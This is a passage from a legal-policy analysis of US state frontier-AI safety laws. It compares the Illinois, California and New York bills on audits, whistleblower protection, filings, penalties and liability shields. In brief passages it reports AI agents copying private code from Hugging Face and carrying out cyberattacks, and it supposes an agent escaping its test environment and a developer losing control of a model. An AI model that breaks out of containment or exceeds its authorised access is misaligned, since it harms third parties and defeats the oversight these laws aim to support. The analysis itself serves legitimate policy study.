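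The developer still chooses its auditor and can replace one it finds too strict. The act also does not say whether selling other services to the developer gives an auditor a "financial interest" in it. Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the public companies they audit. A drafter should explicitly include consulting work in the prohibition on financial interests.

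The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to show later how it reached its conclusion. A statute could let the developer keep the auditor's notes on its premises but forbid the developer to destroy them.

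The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. The report must describe and explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the audit's methods. The lead auditor signs the report.

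Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security information. The RAISE Act, as first introduced in the New York State Senate in March 2025, would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request. That is the better rule, since an official who sees only the redacted copy cannot tell whether the redactions hide a violation.

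SB 315 also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If a developer hired its first auditor in December 2028 and received the report the following March, the public might not see it until April 2029.

The audit covers compliance only with "this Section", which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect employees are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident. Changing "this Section" to "this Act" would close this gap.

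### Why California and New York have no audit

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 1, 2026. The Assembly committee had proposed starting them in 2028, but the final bill set the earlier date. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the auditor's certified report would have included an assessment of compliance, any instances of noncompliance and recommendations.

The main difference from Illinois was that the audit covered the section of SB 1047 containing the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor would therefore have had to consider whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer had followed its own protocol. According to the text on AGORA, the bill also prohibited auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports. SB 315 has no equivalent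 rule. But SB 1047 gave a state agency until January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, a year after the first audits were due to begin.

New York's bill had a similar audit clause when introduced, and Illinois's clause follows it closely, including the 90 days it gives a newly large developer. The New York legislature removed the audit before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Hochul's 2026 rewrite followed SB 53, which had no audit either.

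The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly audits to SB 53 but delayed them to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature then removed the audits, even though they were more than four years away. A shortage of auditors is a reason to wait, but it does not explain the removal. Industry opposition and the recent veto of SB 1047 probably mattered more.

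### A company can pass the audit with a dangerous model

Suppose a large developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 80% on a multiple-choice biology test. One model scores 74%. An executive reviews the score, as the framework requires, and the company releases the model and publishes an accurate report.

An Illinois auditor would check that the framework addresses all ten required subjects, that staff ran the test, that the score was 74% and that the executive reviewed it, and the company would pass. Suppose a safety evaluator then recruits 60 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that resembles making a pathogen. Twelve of the 30 who use the model succeed, compared with one of the 30 who work without it. The model is clearly dangerous on this evidence, even though the company has done everything it promised.

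The auditor would probably never run a trial with novices, because it is entitled to the materials it needs to check compliance and this framework doesn't require such a trial. The audit does cover the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor could object if the company had found the danger and publicly denied it, but in this case the company never looked for it.

A compliance audit still has value. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted its own framework and concluded that it had complied. An auditor would have had to form and sign an independent view. Vague frameworks would also be harder to audit, so auditors might press companies to write clearer ones.

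TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments by auditors is weaker against this kind of audit than it would have been against SB 1047's, because whether staff ran a promised test is mostly a question of fact. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company took reasonable care, which is a legal judgment. A drafter can reduce the problem by asking the evaluator for evidence and an opinion on the risk, and leaving a court to decide whether the developer broke the law.

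Anthropic proposed something close to this in June 2026. Under the proposal, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a developer would give an independent evaluator its unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. The developer could protect confidential information but could not generally restrict criticism. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest this is workable, though Anthropic took part voluntarily.

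Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay published alongside the proposal. He wanted qualified third parties to test large models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. In 2024 the company had said it was not yet obvious what testing standards would be appropriate. Its change of position weakens the argument that developers cannot operate under outside testing, although a large company may find it easier to pay for such tests than its smaller rivals.

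### Who could do the work

No established profession audits frontier models. Accounting firms know how to collect evidence, document it and manage conflicts of interest, but few of their staff can judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Specialist evaluators such as METR have that knowledge but much less experience certifying legal compliance. Teams drawn from both would probably do the best work, and the Illinois competence rule allows them.

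SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, the first phrase usually refers to rules written for financial statements. Other existing standards help with part of the job:

- ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how an organization manages its AI systems.
- The AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary guidance on identifying and reducing risks.
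- SOC 2 reports, which accountants prepare, cover a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality.

Audits, employees and official filings can show whether a company has orderly procedures, but none of them sets a level of biological or cyber risk at which a developer should withhold a model.

California will soon regulate who may audit AI. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state give expert auditors a further credential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry should not "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois will require frontier audits but will not license the auditors.

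According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering from January 1, 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter being audited. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Illinois could copy all of these rules. Newsom later ordered officials to open the registry in 2027, though Mondaq gives the deadline as May 1 in one passage and December 1 in another.

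SB 813 calls its expert auditors independent verification organizations. The June 2026 draft would have created a commission to write two kinds of standards for AI auditors, one for minimum legal compliance and another for safety well beyond it. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the signed law as a "voluntary flexible framework" run by the Government Operations Agency. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill. Several AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it.

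Newsom's order also asked for advice on placing these verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. An on-site auditor could watch staff make decisions instead of reconstructing those decisions a year later, but might also grow too close to the staff.

The supply of auditors is a smaller problem than it seems, because there are only a handful of large frontier developers and even ten audits a year would not require a large profession. The greater danger is that auditors will depend too much on each client. An auditor with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and each client knows that. Demand for auditors may grow through a White House accord, under which developers have promised to use outside auditors, or through the federal FRONTIER Act, which proposes licensed verifiers. Until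 then, a state could assign auditors to companies or require developers to explain publicly why they dismissed an auditor.

### Protection for employees

An auditor visits once a year and sees only the records it knows to ask for, but an employee may find out the same day that a manager has skipped a test. Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing or silencing someone who reports it, though the texts differ on whom they protect.

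| | SB 1047 | New York's bill as introduced | SB 53 and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees generally, including corporate officers and the contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical-harm risks | The same groups | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A violation, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if no law was broken | An unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if no law was broken | A violation, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
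| Anonymous internal channel | Yes | No | Yes, at large developers |

The enacted laws protect "covered employees". The term plainly includes a scientist who tests models for dangerous abilities but probably not an engineer who maintains the company's network, and its definition does not mention contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the result a "mixed picture" and argues that an ideal law would protect anyone able to spot a reasonable risk. In San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one critic complained that legislators had "winnowed" the section down to certain staff and certain threats. The same article reports that other safety groups, some funded by AI firms, urged caution because too much mandatory transparency could hold back leading developers.

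General employment law fills some of the gaps. Suppose a network engineer sees that an AI agent has escaped its test environment. Nobody is hurt, so the company probably does not have to report the escape, but the engineer believes the next one could be disastrous and tells the attorney general.

SB 1047 would have protected the engineer if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 probably would not, because the engineer is not a covered employee, and California's general whistleblower law mainly protects reports of legal violations. Illinois and New York have general laws that also protect private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's law covers former employees and independent contractors too, though workers usually must try to tell their employer first. The engineer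 could therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though New York's frontier act has no provisions on employees.

SB 53 gives covered employees strong remedies. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A successful employee can also recover attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Illinois's SB 315 has neither rule. It does not list retaliation among the violations that carry penalties, and it creates no private right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

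The anonymous reporting channel works almost the same way in California and Illinois. Under the California section published by FindLaw, a large developer must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and must give them monthly updates on its investigation. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that directors and officers must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for those accused in a report. LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of the law, but the clause mentions only covered employees.

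Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team. If only four people ran a test, a detailed report about it can be traced to one of them. A company could lower the risk by having an outside firm receive reports and remove identifying details, but neither law requires this.

Illinois also made a drafting error that could expose employees who make reports to the state. SB 315 exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the employee protections are in Section 20. Section 30 is a general clause about duties under other laws. A court might correct the mistake or find another exemption that applies, but the legislature should fix the section number before the first report arrives.

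### New York's register and the offices behind it

New York relies more on filings. The New York State Legislature's text bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, so a shareholder with 30% would no longer be listed once the company went public.

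Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes ownership. Illinois requires renewal every year. Both states will publish lists of the developers that have filed, which will show for the first time which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. A company missing from the list will face questions, but the statement contains no information about the safety of a developer's models.

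These filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). National Law Review reports that, under current state guidance, each summary of risks from internal use is due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30.

DIGIT is new and was still hiring in the autumn of 2026. In September, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA, a radio station in western New York. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law. Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance software, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The same article reports that the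 state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, and that officials had not said how large the office would become.

Large developers will pay for the office through "pro rata shares" of its costs. The act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If ten developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.04 million. If the department divided the cost in proportion to revenue, a company near the $500 million threshold would pay far less than Google. The department should settle this by rule, and drafters elsewhere should put the formula in the statute.

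DIGIT's power to make rules is the most flexible part of the New York act. Besides asking for fuller reports, the office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks and to share plans and protocols. It probably could not order an independent audit, since this power covers only information and the legislature had already removed an audit requirement from the bill. It could plausibly require each developer to state whether an outsider had checked its compliance and, if so, to publish the findings, which would put some pressure on developers that had not been checked.

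The act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company or test a model, so the office will rely mostly on what developers tell it. A new research center may help. In January 2026 the state announced the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $30 million from donors led by the alumnus Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state, according to the state university system (SUNY, 2026). Hochul launched the center in November alongside the registration portal. The Paypers reports that it will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks.

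Those reviews could expose a weak framework like the one in the biology example, which an Illinois auditor would have to pass. But the act does not mention the center, so it does not require developers to give the center's researchers unreleased models or internal test results. The legislature could add that requirement, with confidentiality rules like those for Illinois auditors.

DIGIT can penalize a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking a framework or hiding an incident. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit to do this work. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will also provide technical expertise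 for investigations across the office. Ten days after the announcement, the office was still recruiting lawyers for the unit, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

In September 2026, James urged people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Without an audit, such tips may be New York's most likely way to learn that a developer's filing is false. The legislature could encourage more tips by restoring the employee section it removed in 2025 and adding an anonymous internal channel.

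## Setting penalties and deciding who can be sued

Audits and tips may reveal violations, but developers have a financial reason to comply only if the penalty is large enough and someone can seek it. California and New York both cut their maximum fines tenfold while drafting their current laws, and both left almost all enforcement to the state attorney general.

### How large the fines are

| Text | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | What the state must show |
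|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model | 30% of that cost | The violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety |
| First RAISE Act | $10 million | $30 million | Any violation of the safety duties |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | A listed violation by a large developer |
| Final RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | The same |
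| SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | The same, or a missing audit |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | An intentional or negligent violation |

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of a training run's cost for a first violation and 30% for each later one, or $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion run. The first RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), set flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. These equal SB 1047's maximums for a $100 million training run, roughly the cheapest that either text covered, so the two bills' maximums differed only for more expensive models.

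Legislators reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act brought the state's fines closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue and a $3 million fine is less than 0.6%. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002%, like a $1 fine for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The maximum European fine for that company would be $1.5 billion.

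Training cost is an imperfect basis for a fine because a company that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model for half the price also halves its maximum fine. Revenue better reflects what a company can afford, but a well-funded start-up with few sales would owe little. A drafter could base the fine on whichever is higher.

### Whether the fines deter

A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier, which spent $150 million on training and released its model without a $5 million filter, had promised that filter in its framework.

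Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $15 million, so a one-in-three chance of paying it would have cancelled the $5 million saving. Under the first RAISE Act, the chance would have had to be one in two. Under the enacted laws, the company would still gain $4 million even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million. If releasing two months early also earned it $20 million in profit, its total gain would be $25 million, and none of the US maximums for a first violation would be high enough to cancel that.

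The total could rise if a court found many violations, but the enacted laws do not define how to count them. Suppose a company's framework requires a safety test every week, and the company skips it for a year. The company would argue that this was one violation, while the attorney general could argue that it was 52. Counting 52 violations would allow fines of up to $52 million in California and $154 million in New York or Illinois, if 51 of them were treated as later violations. A statute should define how to count violations, for instance by treating each week of a continuing violation as a separate one.

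Publicity adds some pressure. A lawsuit by an attorney general can worry customers and investors, and evidence from the case may help people who want to sue the company themselves. The pressure probably matters most to a company that sells to hospitals and banks or is about to offer shares to the public. It matters less if the violation looks like a paperwork error.

A court order can force a company to act when a small fine can't. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both let the attorney general ask for an injunction, so a judge could have ordered the hypothetical company to install its filter or stop offering the model. The enacted laws provide only for fines. An attorney general might get an order under a more general statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice, or the New York law against repeated or persistent illegality. But if the company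 had broken only the frontier act, the judge could probably do no more than order it to publish what the act required or keep the promises in its framework. A state that wants to stop a dangerous release would need both a safety duty and an injunction clause, unless it relies on federal powers to halt a model.

### When the state can seek a fine

SB 1047's condition for its main fines was stricter than New York's, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm, and the bill set no minimum amount of injury or damage. For example, the attorney general could plausibly have called it theft or misappropriation of property when OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face in July 2026. The state would also have had to prove that a violation of the bill, such as careless containment, caused the copying.

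The condition left many violations without a fine. A company that never built the required shutdown capability would have owed nothing until somebody was hurt or the danger became imminent, although a court could have ordered it to build one. The enacted laws let the state seek a fine earlier, for a late report or a skipped test alone. But the maximum fine per violation is the same whether a company that breaks its framework contributes to 60 deaths or harms nobody.

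The two approaches would work well together. A statute could keep fines of around $1 million for missing documents and late reports, and add a much larger maximum, based on revenue or training cost, for violations that cause serious harm or create an imminent danger of it.

### Duties without penalties

All three state laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents, publish a basic transparency report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section of the New York State Senate's amending bill applies only when "a large frontier developer" commits a listed violation. The California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 have the same limit.

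If a start-up with $40 million in revenue trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, lost control of it and hid the incident after somebody died, the company would have broken all three laws but owed no fine under any of them. Consumer-protection law might cover a false public statement, and the victim's family could sue for negligence, but neither would reliably make the company report to the state.

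Legislators may have wanted to spare small companies from large fines, but they could have done this with a lower maximum. At 1% of revenue, for instance, the start-up would owe up to $400,000. A drafter who copies the enacted wording should delete "large" from the parts of the penalty section that cover these shared duties.

Some duties on large developers lack a penalty too. All three laws require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the original for five years, but none lists destroying the original as a violation. New York and Illinois also made a small drafting mistake in their $1,000-a-day penalty for failing to register. The penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but neither act defines "large frontier model". Both legislatures presumably meant a frontier model operated by a large frontier developer.

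### Who may sue

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main fines. New York and Illinois also specify that their acts create no private right of action, so a member of the public can't sue a developer simply for violating the act. The first RAISE Act had the same rule.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, and covered employees can sue over retaliation, but the law does not mention other private lawsuits. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful business practices. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's supreme court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking statute that no longer let customers sue directly. A business that paid for a model because of a misleading safety statement might therefore be able to seek an injunction or its money back. A drafter who wants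 to exclude or allow such suits should say so in the statute.

If only the attorney general can enforce the act, developers avoid conflicting lawsuits and class actions over minor errors in their documents. But the act will go unenforced if the attorney general lacks the staff or political support to sue. California's Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals, offers a compromise. A private person may sue, but only after giving 60 days' notice of the violation and only if public prosecutors have not taken up the case. Businesses complain that this has led to many suits brought mainly for settlement money, so a version for AI should probably cover only serious violations.

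Fines do not compensate victims; in Illinois, for example, they go into a fund for the attorney general's office. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general recover damages, including punitive damages, but it did not specify whose losses they would cover or whether victims would receive the money.

SB 1047 also had two useful protections against evasion that the enacted laws lack. It would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers in exchange for access to a model. It would also have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the state could not otherwise collect. Under the enacted laws, an affiliate's revenue counts when deciding whether a developer is large, but the affiliate does not have to pay the developer's fine. A group could therefore limit what it pays by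 putting its training work in a subsidiary with few assets.

### Enforcement so far

By December 2026, only California's attorney general had been able to enforce one of these laws, because the other two had not taken effect. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had produced no public finding when the press reported on it early in 2026. If the attorney general had sued and proved one violation, OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million, less than 0.01% of its roughly $13 billion in 2025 revenue.

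In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. SB 53 would be a weak basis for such a case. It does not forbid running a dangerous agent, and the state's emergency office had already concluded that the July break-in at Hugging Face was not a reportable incident. To win a fine under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, made a misleading statement, or failed to provide a required document or report. More general laws, such as those on unfair business practices or computer intrusion, are a stronger basis.

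### How a safety statute affects a negligence case

A victim who can't sue under a safety statute may still use it in an ordinary negligence case. In many states, a court can treat the violation of a safety law as carelessness if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The effect varies between the three states:

- In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.
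- In New York, an unexcused violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty is generally negligence in itself.
- In Illinois, the violation is evidence of negligence, and the defendant can answer it by showing that it acted reasonably.

The victim still has to prove that the violation caused the injury. This rules out most suits based on a disclosure law, because publishing a transparency report a week late rarely hurts anyone. A victim has a better chance when a company violates its own safety framework. Suppose a company promises to block large transfers of model weights, switches off the block to save time, and loses the weights to thieves who use them in an attack. The company has breached a statutory duty, and the breach helped cause the harm.

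Even then, a court might hesitate to make a developer's framework the legal standard of care. The legislature required the developer to follow its framework, but the developer wrote it, and courts usually treat a company's internal rules only as evidence of what care requires. If the framework set the standard, a developer that promised a great deal could lose a case that a developer with an empty framework would win. Some judges may also think that a legislature that ruled out private lawsuits did not want violations to have this effect.

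SB 1047's specific duties, such as maintaining a shutdown capability, would have helped plaintiffs by giving them a definite requirement they could show the developer had breached. Proving a breach of its duty of reasonable care would have added little, because that duty largely repeated negligence law.

Compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but it is usually not conclusive, because courts tend to treat safety statutes as minimums. Compliance with a disclosure law should be even weaker evidence, because a published framework shows only that a company had a plan, and the jury has to decide whether the plan was good enough. The invented company could prove that it followed its framework exactly and still lose because it ignored its own biologists.

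SB 1047, both versions of the RAISE Act, SB 53 and SB 315 all contain a clause preserving existing "rights or remedies" and duties under other laws. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that the statute has replaced negligence law. But none of these clauses specifies how much weight a court should give to a violation of the statute or to compliance with it. A drafter could add that a violation is evidence of negligence, and that compliance is evidence of care but does not prove it conclusively.

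### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In February 2026 Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill with the opposite effect. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them "intentionally or recklessly". To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, resulting from a weapon of mass destruction or from crimes the model committed without meaningful human intervention.

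Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A company that tested its model, found it could help a novice make a pathogen, and released it anyway might have lost the shield. A company whose protocol never called for that test would probably have kept the shield, because it was careless but did not know of the danger. The bill therefore gave developers a reason to write undemanding protocols and avoid looking for risks beyond them.

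The threshold also meant that a careless developer could owe less when its model contributed to more deaths. If a court awarded $5 million for each death, the developer could owe $495 million for 99 deaths but would owe nothing for 100.

Other parts of the wording widened the shield further. The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", so it could have stopped monitoring for misuse the day after release. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, had already signed the European code, so they might have gained the shield without doing anything new. Developers that took either route were "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)". Because that subsection also contained the exception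 for intentional and reckless conduct, a developer could have argued that the exception no longer applied, though a court would probably have kept it.

Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reported from an April hearing that the bill was "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI defended the approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

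Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who gave SB 3444 little chance of passing and cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence of what people think about an exemption that companies must meet conditions to receive, because it came from an opponent of the bill and the question, as Wisor described it, did not mention any conditions.

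At the same hearing, senators presented bills to expand liability. One would have made companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information caused physical or financial harm, and another would have defined AI as a product. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association objected that liability for the ideas an AI system produces would violate the First Amendment. That objection is stronger against liability for a chatbot's advice than against liability for a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent.

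SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Hashim's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI had by then promised to do all it could to get SB 315 enacted, and that a spokesperson described getting legislation right as an iterative process. The law that Illinois passed preserves existing remedies.

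### Should compliance earn protection from lawsuits?

The best argument for a liability shield is that negligence law is unpredictable and can discourage developers from investigating dangers. A developer that could rely on an approved set of precautions might invest more in them and be more open about the dangers it found. The victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe could not recover most of their losses anyway, so a shield would cost them less than it seems.

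But they could still collect something, and a developer worth $50 billion has a strong reason to avoid a $10 billion judgment. SB 3444 would have removed that reason in return for documents whose contents the developer chose. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. Courts have not put AI in that category, so negligence is the fairer comparison, but SB 3444 required less than negligence law too.

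Congress has limited liability for other dangerous or essential products, but it has usually given victims something in return. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability but requires reactor owners to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide roughly $16 billion for victims. Since October 1988, people injured by childhood vaccines have had to apply to a fund before they can sue the manufacturer. The fund is financed by a tax on each dose, and applicants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. SB 3444 did not require insurance or create a compensation fund.

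A more defensible trade would protect developers only for precautions that someone else has approved and checked. An early version of California's SB 813 moved in this direction by offering developers a defense against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. A legislature could instead have courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the victim shows that the developer knew of a serious danger the certifier missed. The developer would also have to keep following the approved precautions after release and carry enough insurance to pay victims who overcome the presumption.

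## Weighing the burden on smaller developers

A rule that costs Google almost nothing may be a serious expense for a start-up. Opponents made this argument against SB 1047 in 2024 and have repeated it against later bills. Some parts of the argument are much stronger than others.

### The objection

The argument is that a small team with enough investment can still challenge the largest AI companies, but a safety law adds costs, such as legal advice, that are no lower for a small company. The law may also make developers responsible for what other people do with their models. This is hardest on developers that publish their weights, because they cannot control the people who download them. Large companies can pay the costs or stop publishing weights. If they stop, start-ups and universities that build on open models would lose access to new ones, and the leading companies would face less competition.

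Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organized a founders' letter against SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm academic research. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that legal uncertainty would raise compliance costs and that developers would face liability for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. Even after amendments to help open-source developers, the coalition thought the bill "still makes AI business too risky in California", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis.

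Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that the fines in the first version of the RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies. Senator Gounardes replied that he had written the bill so that it would not apply to them. That September, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53 allowed a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. TechNet complained mainly about audits in its objection to SB 315.

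### What the enacted laws require below $500 million

The texts from AGORA, the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly give smaller frontier developers a short list of duties. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less must:

- publish a basic transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its website and contact details, the release date, and the model's languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions
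- report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk
- explain any redactions in its published documents, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the originals for five years
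- in California and Illinois, not punish or silence covered employees who report dangers
- in California and Illinois, inform those employees of their rights through a workplace notice or a yearly letter

A smaller developer does not have to provide a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, quarterly reports on internal use or an anonymous channel for employees. It is also exempt from the Illinois audit and from registration and fees in New York and Illinois. It owes no civil penalty if it neglects its remaining duties, so it cannot receive the million-dollar fine for a paperwork error.

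SB 53 requires only large developers to publish summaries of risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum lists these summaries among the things every frontier developer must publish, so a start-up relying on that account would overestimate what it has to do.

Most start-ups have no duties under these laws because they build products on other companies' models. The laws also do not treat sharing a model as deployment when the main purpose is to let others help develop or evaluate it. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception, which should let a company give a university a model to study without first publishing a report.

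A start-up can lose its status as a smaller developer by being acquired or by growing. If a company with $2 billion in revenue buys control of it, the buyer's revenue also counts toward the threshold. A company whose own yearly revenue passes $500 million in December needs a published framework on January 1 in California and, from 2027, in New York. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days, but only to meet the audit requirement. A drafter could allow the same 90 days for all the additional duties.

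### What compliance might cost

In 2024 the Assembly committee called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous". It reasoned that they covered only models costing more than $100 million to train and that they resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow. This reasoning did not include an estimate of the hours involved.

Anthropic similarly wrote in a letter supporting SB 53 that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in September 2025. The letter is good evidence that the extra burden on Anthropic was low, but weak evidence about the burden on a company that has never written a system card.

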